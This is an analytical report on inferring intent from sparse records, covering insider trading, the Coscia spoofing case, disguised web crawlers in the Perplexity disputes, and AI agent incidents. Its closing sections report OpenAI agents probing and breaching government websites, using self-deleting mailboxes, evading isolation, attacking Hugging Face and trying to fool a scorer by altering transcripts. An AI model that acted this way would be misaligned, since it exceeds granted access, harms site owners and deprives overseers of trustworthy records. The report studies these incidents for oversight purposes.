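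A market maker can't tell from an anonymous order whether the buyer heard a secret at work or from a friend, so any change in price impact after *Newman* should have affected both groups. If the two groups trade similar stocks, a difference between them is better evidence of a response to the law than a change in everybody's trading would be.

After *Newman*, the dollar volume of people trading on second-hand information rose by about 0.31 standard deviations. Under Bharara, a normalised measure of insiders' share of trading fell by 66.9% in his district. Insiders there also became choosier, and the average value of the tips they acted on rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Price impact doesn't explain this choosiness well, because the insider in Kyle's model would trade at least a little on even a minor tip.

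The evidence on timing is less clear. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's model predicts that insiders trade earlier when legal risk rises. Their estimates are in the predicted direction for both events, but only the *Newman* estimate is statistically significant. In Qiao and Xia's model, an insider can instead respond to legal risk by waiting until just before the announcement. The timing of a trade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how detection works.

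### The insiders who are missing from the files

All of these case files leave out insiders who were never caught. Patel and Putnins put SEC insider trading prosecutions at about 50 a year, which they treat as a lower bound on how much insider trading occurs.

Leaving out insiders who weren't caught can badly distort estimates of the typical trade size. Suppose 100 insiders each make up 2% of a day's trading and another 100 each make up 20%, and the regulator catches 5% of the first group and 50% of the second. The files then contain 5 small traders and 50 large ones. Their median is 20%, although half of all insiders traded a tenth as much. Meulbroek's 11% may be too high for the same reason.

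Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this kind of selection makes their estimates too low. A regulator who looks for unusual volume will mostly find people who ignored the danger, and those people should respond least to a change in the law. As a check, they looked separately at cases that exchanges, brokers and similar bodies had referred to the SEC, probably because of unusual trading. Even these insiders responded to both events.

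The argument accounts for selection by volume, but not for prosecutors' choice of which cases to pursue. If prosecutors dropped their smaller cases against people who traded on second-hand tips after *Newman* was decided, the average trade size in the remaining case files would rise even if nobody traded differently.

*Does Insider Trading Law Change Behavior?* (2017) avoids this problem by using prices instead of case files. It compares how much takeover targets' shares rose before the announcement in periods before and after *Newman*, allowing for published rumours. The average rise more than tripled after the ruling. This measure includes the effect of insiders who were never caught, but it can't show whether each insider bought more or whether more people traded on tips. Together with the case files, it is fairly strong evidence that fear of the law restrains insider trading, though it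 doesn't show that any particular small order was small for that reason.

### Showing the exchange what the market cannot see

The exchange has a fuller record than other traders do. An iceberg order for 1,000 futures contracts might display 50 at a time, with the next 50 appearing only after the previous 50 have traded. The exchange holds the instruction for all 1,000. Other traders sometimes look for such orders by sending many tiny "ping" orders and seeing which ones fill.

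Orders on the exchanges of CME Group, the largest operator of futures markets, look anonymous to the market, but the exchange knows who is trading because every trader has a registered identifier. This description comes from Kim, McGill and colleagues' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear a case. European Union rules also require order records to identify the algorithm behind a decision to trade. Such an identifier would help an investigator separate one AI agent's orders from those of other programs on the same account.

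Such records have gaps. In Chakravarty's data, the audit trail lacked the details of orders that brokers had carried across the trading floor by hand. Brokers reported whether a client was an institution, and nobody else checked. Anonymity wasn't complete either, since market makers could look up which broker had sent an order and believed they could recognise certain clients' habits.

Although traders may hide an order's size from the market, they may not display an order as a decoy.

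### One statute, three standards of intent

In 2010, Congress outlawed spoofing and a few other "disruptive practices" in US futures markets. The law, as published by FindLaw, forbids trading that "violates bids or offers", trading that shows intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution during the closing period, and spoofing, which means making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone can accept it.

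The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, explained in 2013 that each ban has its own standard of intent. Violating bids or offers means buying above the lowest price on offer or selling below the highest bid. The ban on this requires no intent, because such a trade damages the market's ability to find the right price whatever the trader was thinking. For conduct during the closing period, recklessness is enough, which the CFTC defines as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the trader can hardly have been unaware of it.

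Spoofing requires more than recklessness. A trader who cancels an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade hasn't spoofed, even if the order misled others. The CFTC looks at the market context and the trader's pattern of activity, including which orders filled. A single order can be enough if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before execution, and a partial fill doesn't automatically rule out spoofing.

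The difference makes sense because an investigator can usually tell whether a buyer paid too much by comparing the purchase record with the prices on offer at that moment. A cancelled order, however, looks the same whether the trader changed their mind or always meant to cancel it.

### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia was the first person criminally prosecuted under the spoofing ban. *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple's 2017 opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes about ten weeks of trading in 2011. In one round, Coscia's program offered to sell five copper contracts at 32,755, above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. The apparent demand raised the price, and the five contracts sold. Next, the program placed an order to buy five contracts at 32,750, offered 184 for sale to push the price back down, bought its five,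 and cancelled the rest. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Cancellation alone was weak evidence of spoofing. Coscia's defence said that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, cancel about 98% of their orders. Coscia's large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange went unfilled 99.92% of the time. If both figures are right, his large orders were only about 1.02 times as likely to go unfilled as an ordinary high-frequency trader's orders.

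Comparing Coscia's small orders with his large ones was far more informative. On one exchange, 35.61% of his small orders filled, against 0.08% of his large ones. On a second exchange, about 52% of the small orders and 0.5% of the large ones filled. A compliance director there testified that traders normally place orders of about the same size and cancel them at the same rate. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

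These figures could still have an innocent explanation. A large order exposes a trader to a larger loss, so a cautious trader might cancel it sooner. Coscia gave a similar explanation at trial. In an earlier deposition, he had answered "That's just how it was programmed" when asked why the program protected only the large orders from being filled.

Testimony from the programmer, Jeremiah Park, made the innocent explanation much harder to believe. He said Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to "pump" the market. Park had designed them to avoid being filled. The program cancelled them after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as any part of one filled, or once the small orders had filled. Caution could explain the first two rules, but it explains the third less well, because the large orders became useless to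 Coscia once the small orders on the other side had filled.

Coscia's lawyers compared his orders with several lawful types. A partial-fill order cancels its remainder after a set amount has traded. A trader who places a stop-loss order, which limits losses if the price moves the wrong way, hopes never to use it. A trader who sends a batch of ping orders expects to cancel most of them. In Kim and colleagues' account, each of the program's three rules was common and lawful, and traders had no notice that combining them was a crime. They also stressed that Coscia's orders were real. Anyone could have accepted them while they were open, and some people did.

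The court upheld Coscia's conviction and three-year prison sentence. Ripple accepted that stop-loss and iceberg orders may go unfilled or hide a trader's full intentions, but reasoned that traders design them to execute under certain conditions, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to evade execution. The orders were deceptive even though they were real, because they created a false impression of supply and demand. The jury could infer his intent from the evidence as a whole, although no single piece necessarily proved it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

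Coscia misled other traders but didn't hide his orders from the exchange. Both sides agreed on which trader identifiers belonged to him and his staff, and investigators used them to identify his orders. The prosecution had a complete record of what he did, but still relied on Park's testimony to help show why he did it.

### A trading policy that nobody designed to spoof

A learned trading policy might leave the same record as a deliberate spoofer, with no programmer who could explain the intent behind it. Byrd's agent learned a spoofing pattern from a reward for profit alone. Byrd points out that a human could hardly spoof by accident, but a program's owner could do so without knowing it. Because the CFTC does not count reckless trading as spoofing, Byrd suggests that such accidental spoofing may not be a violation.

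Much of the evidence against Coscia would still be available. Investigators could compare the fill rates of the policy's large and small orders and measure how long each kind stayed open. They could also recover something like its cancellation rules by testing it in a simulated market. They could have another trader move to accept a large order, see whether the policy cancels it, and repeat the test with no small order waiting on the other side. A policy that posts large orders only when it has a small order to fill, and withdraws them whenever someone tries to accept, is using them as Coscia did.

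Such experiments could show what the orders are for, but not that a person wanted them for that purpose, and a court would normally look for a person's intent. A human trader's intent is easy to infer from the pattern, because someone who repeatedly places decoys by hand almost certainly knows they are doing it. The owner of a learned policy may know only that it makes money, so Coscia's remark about how the program was written would be a better answer from that owner than it was from him.

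Investigators would therefore need other evidence about the people involved, such as who chose the reward, whether anyone tested the policy for spoofing, and what happened after the first alert. An owner who saw a report showing fill rates like Coscia's and kept the policy running would be in a much worse position than one who had never seen it. Unfortunately, this gives owners and developers a reason not to test for spoofing, since testing creates evidence of what they knew and those who check only the profit can truthfully claim ignorance.

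### Whether to keep the intent test

The courts have continued to treat spoofing as a matter of intent. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit ruled in *United States v. Smith* that spoofing counts as fraud, according to *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The defendants, three former JPMorgan traders, had argued that their orders did not misrepresent an essential part of any bargain. The court also made it very hard to appeal a judge's refusal to instruct the jury on good faith. That could matter to the owner of a learned policy, whose main defence might be an honest belief that the policy traded lawfully. The case was about human traders, so it leaves open whose intent would count when a policy has learned to spoof.

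The best legal argument for keeping the intent test comes from *Coscia*. The defence said the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague, and Judge Ripple answered that having to prove intent limits whom prosecutors can charge. Without that limit, a ban on placing and cancelling orders would cover much of modern trading. Kim and colleagues think the ban is too broad even with the intent test, since traders lawfully place many orders they expect to cancel. They also object to basing fraud on intent alone when every order has some effect on the market.

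The case for judging trading algorithms by their effects is that spoofing does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Order-book traders in Byrd's simulation lost money to a policy that had no human spoofer behind it. The CFTC already takes this approach to trades that violate bids or offers. A similar rule for algorithms would stop owners from benefiting by not checking what their algorithms do, because they would be liable for a spoofing pattern even if no one had noticed it. Byrd doesn't go that far, but proposes codifying best practices for avoiding spoofing even where it may not be illegal.

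An effects rule has to define the forbidden effect, which is harder for spoofing than for overpaying. For example, a regulator could require that at least 1% of large orders be filled. Coscia's 0.08% would violate that rule, but so might some lawful strategies that rely on frequent cancellation. A policy trained under the rule could also learn to let just over 1% of its decoys fill, as long as the profits from spoofing still covered the losses. Similarly, a detection penalty can teach an agent to stay below the threshold that triggers a monitor's alarm.

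A recklessness standard would be a compromise. Congress already applies one to trading during the closing period, but extending it to spoofing would require a change in the law. Prosecutors would then have to show that the danger of spoofing was too obvious for the owner to miss, not that the owner wanted the policy to spoof. They might show, for instance, that the owner trained a policy on profit alone, let it post and cancel large orders, and never checked how often those orders filled. An owner who ran such checks and acted on the results would be safer from prosecution than one who avoided them.

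## Web crawlers: low load and hidden identity

A futures exchange can identify who sent each order because every trader has a registered identifier. Websites have no comparable identifier for their visitors. A visitor's software sends a short description of itself with each request, but whoever wrote the software can make it say anything.

People who complain about "low-visibility" scraping can mean either that a crawler puts so little load on the server that nobody notices it, or that the crawler hides who operates it.

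A crawler lowers its load by requesting fewer pages a minute, visiting when the site is quiet, and keeping copies so that it doesn't download the same page twice. Suppose the museum's website has 5,000 pages of 200 kilobytes each, and about 250 of them change in a week. A crawler that downloads every page weekly transfers a gigabyte a week. One that keeps copies can check with the server which pages have changed and download only those, about 50 megabytes. If it spreads its 5,000 requests evenly over the week, one arrives every two minutes.

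A crawler puts the same load on a server whether or not it declares its identity. It declares its identity mainly through its *user-agent string*, the line of text that names the software making the request. The operator can also publish the network addresses its crawler uses, give contact details, or sign each request.

| | Operator declared | Operator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Low load** | A crawler that fetches a page every two minutes under its own name | A crawler that fetches a page every two minutes and presents itself as an ordinary browser |
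| **High load** | A badly configured crawler that floods the site but gives a contact address | A scraper that copies the whole site at full speed from many addresses |

The museum can email the operator of the badly configured crawler or slow that crawler down. It can't do either with the slow crawler that looks like a browser, and it may never learn that there is a problem.

Hiding the operator can also make the load look lower than it is. If one crawler sends a request a minute from each of a hundred addresses, a site that counts requests by address records a hundred slow visitors, but its server still has to deliver a hundred pages a minute.

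A polite crawler and an evasive one can both fetch a page a minute, so a slow pace alone is not evidence of motive. A true name is better evidence because it makes a crawler easy to block, and an operator trying to avoid the site owner's notice would have little reason to give one. But an operator who names one crawler may also run a second one anonymously.

### What robots.txt can do

Robots.txt is a plain text file at a fixed place on a website. Each group of lines names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site to leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the format as RFC 9309 in 2022.

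Compliance is voluntary. The standard states that the rules are not a form of access control, and a crawler that never reads the file still receives the pages. An owner who wants to enforce a ban needs a firewall that recognises the crawler and refuses its requests. A rule against a named crawler works only if the crawler identifies itself by that name.

The robots.txt file also contains little about load. Some owners add a line asking crawlers to wait between requests, but it isn't part of the standard and not every crawler follows it. Ignoring the file isn't the same as hiding, since a crawler can enter a forbidden part of the site under its real name, and the owner then knows whom to complain about.

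### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites, accused the AI company Perplexity of using disguised web crawlers. Perplexity runs a service that answers questions using web pages. Some Cloudflare customers had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but complained that it could still access their content.

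*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, reports that Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover. Cloudflare gave each one a robots.txt file forbidding all crawlers and firewall rules against Perplexity's declared ones. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity answered with details of their content.

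Perplexity first used its declared crawler. After the firewall blocked it, requests arrived labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses and their networks kept changing. When Cloudflare blocked this traffic too, Perplexity used other websites to answer, and its answers became vaguer.

Corral and colleagues ran the same test on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its crawler read the ban in robots.txt and stopped. When they lifted the ban but showed the crawler a block page, it stopped again, and no other crawler followed.

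Cloudflare also searched its whole network for traffic with the same technical fingerprint. It counted 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler, so 11% to 23% of the total was undeclared. The undeclared requests reached tens of thousands of domains. If 5 million requests were spread evenly over 50,000 domains, each would get about a hundred a day, or one every 14 minutes. Few site owners would notice that load, but the accusation was that the crawler hid its identity.

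Perplexity rejected Cloudflare's analysis as technically flawed, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It said Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million unrelated requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for AI agents, for Perplexity's own traffic, and that it uses BrowserBase only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page in response to a user's question isn't crawling, because it takes only what that user needs. Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing* quotes Perplexity calling Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally inadequate" for telling assistants from threats.

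The charge of misattribution matters most for the network-wide count, which depends on a fingerprint that outsiders can't check. It matters much less for the test, because a stray program might find and visit a new domain but wouldn't put the contents into Perplexity's answers. If BrowserBase's machines fetched those pages, they presumably did so for Perplexity.

The argument about users is reasonable when it comes to load, because fetching a few pages for one question puts far less load on a site than copying everything. It also raises a fair question about whether robots.txt, written for crawlers, should bind a person's assistant. But it doesn't explain the disguise, since Perplexity-User is a declared name and software that fetches pages for users can evidently identify itself. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* similarly concludes that Perplexity reframed the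 main accusation without disputing it.

The test is good evidence about Perplexity's conduct. Because the domains were new, Perplexity probably hadn't read the pages before the ban or found them in an old search index. The comparison with ChatGPT shows that a similar service could stop when told to. But Corral and colleagues don't report how many domains they used or how many questions they asked, so we can't tell how consistently the pattern appeared.

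It is weaker evidence about purpose. Perplexity may have built the second route to get past owners who had refused it. That route would work only while the owner didn't recognise the visitor, which would make it concealment from a counterparty. Alternatively, Perplexity's software may hand any page that fails to load to an outside browser service, whose normal settings include Chrome's name and changing addresses. In that case, those settings could be in place without anyone at Perplexity having chosen them to hide anything. Under either explanation, the declared crawler would fail and an apparent Chrome user would arrive.

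Cloudflare could have tested whether the disguised visitor was evading refusals or serving as a general backup for broken pages by varying why the declared crawler failed. Half of the new domains would explicitly refuse the declared crawler, and the other half would return an ordinary technical fault. If the disguised visitor came only after refusals, a general backup would be a poor explanation. If it came equally often after both, a backup would be much more plausible, though Perplexity would still have known since August 2025 that the backup also got past refusals.

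Cloudflare also had a commercial reason to publish. It sells tools for blocking bots, and Corral and colleagues explain in the same post how customers can use them against Perplexity. As Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* notes, Cloudflare had announced a month earlier that it would block AI crawlers by default. It had also begun letting sites ask AI companies to pay for crawling. This commercial motive doesn't make the observations wrong, and anybody with a new domain can repeat the test. But a later test couldn't settle what happened in 2025, because Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour to change after they published.

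### Shopping agents that look like customers

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon is about an agent that acts inside a customer's account. Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025, has an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. The browser sends requests to Amazon from the user's own computer and identifies itself as Google Chrome.

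An agent buying a pack of batteries needs roughly the same pages as a customer would, so the dispute isn't about server load. The costs Amazon claimed in court included many hours of staff time spent detecting Comet and building tools to block it.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer argued that agents should identify themselves openly so that Amazon can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk. Researchers had shown that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack Comet's assistant. Kaba also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that customers might miss important product information.

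Perplexity replied in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) that an AI assistant "must be indistinguishable from you", because it visits a website with its user's credentials, permissions and rights. It accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition with its own AI tools.

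Using Chrome's name is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many sites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the names of established ones, which is why Chrome's user-agent string includes Mozilla and Safari. Vivaldi, a browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly uses Chrome's string unchanged, and Brave often does something similar.

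Compatibility can't explain a change made in response to a block. The marketing news site PPC Land reports Amazon's allegation that it blocked Comet on 19 August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version designed to get round the block. If that is right, it is the best evidence in the case that Perplexity meant to keep Amazon from recognising the agent. But the two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block, and no court has decided this.

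Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later.

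On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that the anti-hacking law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without permission. On the evidence so far, the user rather than Perplexity accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law might make ordinary customers criminals for using the assistant.

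Amazon argued that the user can't be acting alone, because the assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork finds this unpersuasive on technical grounds, because Perplexity could keep the assistant working by putting a smaller model on the user's computer, and Amazon would presumably still object.

The ruling settles little about concealment. Smith put the missing user-agent string "at the core of the dispute" and noted that declaring the agent would let Amazon block it, but decided the case on the meaning of "access". The opinion leaves other legal claims open, and Amazon may still regulate its store through its terms of service.

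Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The latest ruling, on 10 September 2026, left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

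Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. At launch, Meta had said that Muse can use people's passwords without seeing them.

The move to contract law could change whether hiding an agent's identity from a shop counts as evading oversight. A shop is normally a counterparty rather than an overseer, and the user who gave the instructions can see what the agent does. But Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. If a court finds that this gives Amazon a right to inspect agents in its store, then Amazon is an overseer too, and an agent disguised to escape that inspection is evading oversight.

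### Signed requests

Anyone can copy a crawler's name. Published IP addresses are harder to fake, but they change, many customers of a cloud company may share them, and they don't help identify an agent that runs on its user's own computer. An IETF working group has therefore been developing Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to sign their requests.

The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The bot uses the private key to sign each request, and the signature covers details such as the site's address and the signature's expiry time. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a copied one won't work on a different site or after it expires.

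Signatures let a site measure load separately from checking identity. If the museum gets one request a minute from each of a hundred addresses, all signed with the same key, it knows that one operator is requesting a hundred pages a minute. It can set a limit for that key, however many addresses the operator uses. It can also let a slow signed crawler through without wondering why it is slow.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests when Cloudflare tested Perplexity. Cloudflare lets websites use these signatures to treat AI agents differently from other verified bots. Signing is harder for agents like Comet's, because software on a user's computer can't keep a key secret from that user. The company behind the agent would probably have to sign each request on its own servers.

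A missing signature is hard to interpret while many harmless bots don't sign. Suppose the museum has 100 automated visitors and ten of them are hiding. If half of the other 90 sign, 45 harmless bots and the ten hiding ones are unsigned, so 18% of the unsigned bots are hiding. If 81 of the 90 sign, that share rises to 53%. The museum has to exclude human visitors before calculating this, since they don't sign either.

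### Why an honest operator might not sign

One objection is privacy. A signature can name the company that runs an agent without naming the person who sent it. But if the company gives each customer's agent its own key, websites can recognise the same person across sites, including on a site about an illness. Anonymous credentials might help, since they let an agent prove it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. A site could then no longer add up one operator's requests, unless the credential also limited how often the agent could use it.

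Requiring signatures could also hurt competition. Somebody has to decide which keys to trust, and a new search engine could sign every request correctly and still be shut out because nobody has heard of it. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, from which it removed Perplexity after the test, and also sells the tools that sites use to act on such lists. Educated Guesswork objects to a related idea, requiring browsers to prove to a site what software they are running, because sites could then keep people from using the software of their choice. Web Bot Auth is for bots, but sites that refused all unsigned traffic would put similar pressure on people's browsers.

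Large crawler operators also have market power. If one crawler gathers pages for both a search engine and an AI service, a site owner can't refuse the AI service without also disappearing from the search results. Cloudflare wants Britain's competition regulator to require separate crawlers for the two. Signatures would identify the crawler but not how its operator used the pages.

The objection most relevant to concealment is that some sites block every agent that identifies itself. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Amazon updated its robots.txt file to restrict AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. At the time, Amazon was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. Blocking can also teach agents to hide what they are during training, since an agent rewarded for finishing its tasks does better if it looks like an ordinary visitor.

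Whether an operator gains by disguising an agent can depend on how the site treats declared agents. Suppose a visit is worth one point to the operator, and a disguised agent gets in 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the site catches it and the operator loses two points. Disguise is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average. An operator who cares only about points will declare the agent if declared agents get in more than 70% of the time. If the site turns all declared agents away, disguise is the better choice unless the site catches at least a third of disguised agents.

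To learn why agents hide, a site could admit signed agents at a modest rate in some weeks, chosen at random and announced in advance, and refuse them in others. If disguised visits fell in the weeks when signed agents were admitted, the refusals were probably one reason for the disguise. If they didn't fall, the operators might have other reasons, such as protecting their users' privacy or avoiding the work of adding signatures, or they might not trust the site to keep admitting signed agents.

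## Incidents in which AI agents left few traces

Investigators of three incidents reported between December 2025 and October 2026 had very different records, which affected what they could learn about motive. One team had only public traces, another could read the agents' reasoning text, and the third had the developer's own logs.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

During 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating looked up statistics on public bodies' websites and sometimes went where they had no permission to be. Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity firm, spent 48 hours reconstructing their activity between March and September, using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe agents looking for Australian health and prescription figures, United Nations trade figures and American university statistics.

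The agents worked in a sandbox that restricted their web access, and they turned to outside services when they had trouble getting the data. They also asked some sites for configuration files that owners don't mean to publish, and sent a US education database the kind of request hackers use to extract extra records. Majid and colleagues found no evidence that these attempts worked. Agents did get into several systems where organisations test web pages before publishing them, including one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. As far as Majid and colleagues know, the data the agents retrieved there was already public. A week earlier, Kovacs (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that the research group Transluce had also found agents probing data providers for flaws during routine tasks.

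Much of this activity was publicly visible. At least one of the outside services publishes searchable reports of what it processes. One agent posted a message on a public wiki asking for the Australian prescription figures and for ways to retrieve them. An administrator later deleted the message, but a copy survives.

Other records had disappeared or were closed to outsiders, so Majid and colleagues couldn't rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), adds that agents opened private accounts on a website analytics service, which concealed their searches. They also created temporary mailboxes, one set to delete itself after 48 hours. Despite the headline, the story reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

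There is a harmless explanation for all of this. Many services require an email address, an agent has none of its own, and a disposable mailbox is the quickest way to get one. These mailboxes often delete themselves by default, so the agent may never have considered deletion. A private account may also have been the easiest way to keep using the analytics service. The wiki message fits this explanation, because an agent worried about being noticed would be unlikely to ask strangers for help in public.

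But the agent that posted on the wiki may not be the one that created the mailbox, and we can infer little about one agent's motives from another's openness. The mailbox and the private accounts reduced what outsiders could see, and some of the agents had done things that a website owner would object to. In August, OpenAI admitted that some of its models had tried and failed to delete or change logs of their actions in internal testing. That makes deliberate hiding more plausible, although those tests involved different tasks.

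Asymmetric's evidence fits both a small footprint and concealment. OpenAI and the companies whose services the agents used hold most of the evidence that would distinguish the two.

| Evidence | If the agent wanted convenience | If the agent wanted to avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| The mailbox's settings | Deletion after 48 hours was the default or the only option | The agent changed a longer default |
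| Other services it considered | It took the first one that worked | It passed over an equally easy one that kept records |
| When agents used disposable accounts | As often for plain lookups as after forbidden requests | Mostly after forbidden requests |
| Reasoning text from that step | About getting past a registration page | About who might read the mailbox later |
| A repeat of the task with an equally easy permanent mailbox | It uses the permanent one | It still looks for one that deletes itself |

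The service's settings would be the easiest to check. If it deletes every mailbox after 48 hours, the deletion is not evidence of hiding, but investigators would still need to find out why the agent chose that service. The timing of the accounts would need more care, because agents might make forbidden requests mainly when a task is difficult, and difficult tasks might also require more accounts. Investigators would therefore have to compare tasks of similar difficulty.

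Even if the agent deleted the mailbox deliberately, it might not have been trying to hide it from OpenAI. The company discovered the Australian incidents by reviewing its own training and evaluation activity, so it evidently had useful records that the mailbox's disappearance didn't affect. If the agent expected only website owners or other outsiders to look for the mailbox, deleting it would be concealment from counterparties. It would be evasion of oversight if the agent expected OpenAI or a public authority investigating the break-ins to look there.

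### OpenAI's account

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for models that accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), agents broke into a Medicare data portal but did not access individuals' medical records. The other incidents affected the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI classed visits to the Institute of Health and Welfare as less serious because they "seemed consistent with public access".

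A spokesperson told AFP that most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research, and that models often turn to government websites because they are authoritative. This explains why the agents were on those sites, and Asymmetric's findings about their tasks support it, but it doesn't explain the private accounts or the mailbox.

OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, about two months after they happened, and notified the Medicare agency on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and OpenAI admitted that it had botched its response to the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported.

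OpenAI was responsible for these delays, so they don't count as concealment by the agents. Because of the delays, the agents could go unnoticed for two months without hiding anything from the company. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and serves stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff, but outsiders can't check this claim.

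### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

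METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in 2026. It reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

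The agents left a large footprint, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Just before that, on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal OpenAI system and led to a security investigation. The case matters here because some of the agents also tried to hide what they were doing, and investigators could read their reasons.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that agents had looked into altering their own transcripts because the agents believed a scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer in the permitted way.

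OpenAI wasn't running any such check. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make a scorer accept it, although submitting the answer would have worked. The monitoring they expected therefore shaped their conduct.

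In the cases METR saw, all the agents that gave a reason for altering a transcript said it was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They rarely wrote about escaping people's notice, and the clearest examples concerned the organisations they were attacking. For instance, one agent wrote a bland, misleading description for a malicious submission to Hugging Face.

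Fooling the scorer still counts as evading oversight. The scorer checks the agent's work for the evaluator, so an agent that hides cheating from the scorer also hides it from the evaluator, whether or not the agent has a person in mind. But the motive affects what the agent is likely to do next. Once an agent learns that nobody will score its transcript, it has no reason to alter the transcript if it only wants to pass, but it still has a reason if it wants to keep OpenAI's staff from finding out.

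Investigators with only the altered transcripts might well have concluded that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff, but the agents' reasoning suggested a narrower motive. The agents showed little interest in altering the reasoning itself, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why. One possibility it suggests is that the agents had learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it.

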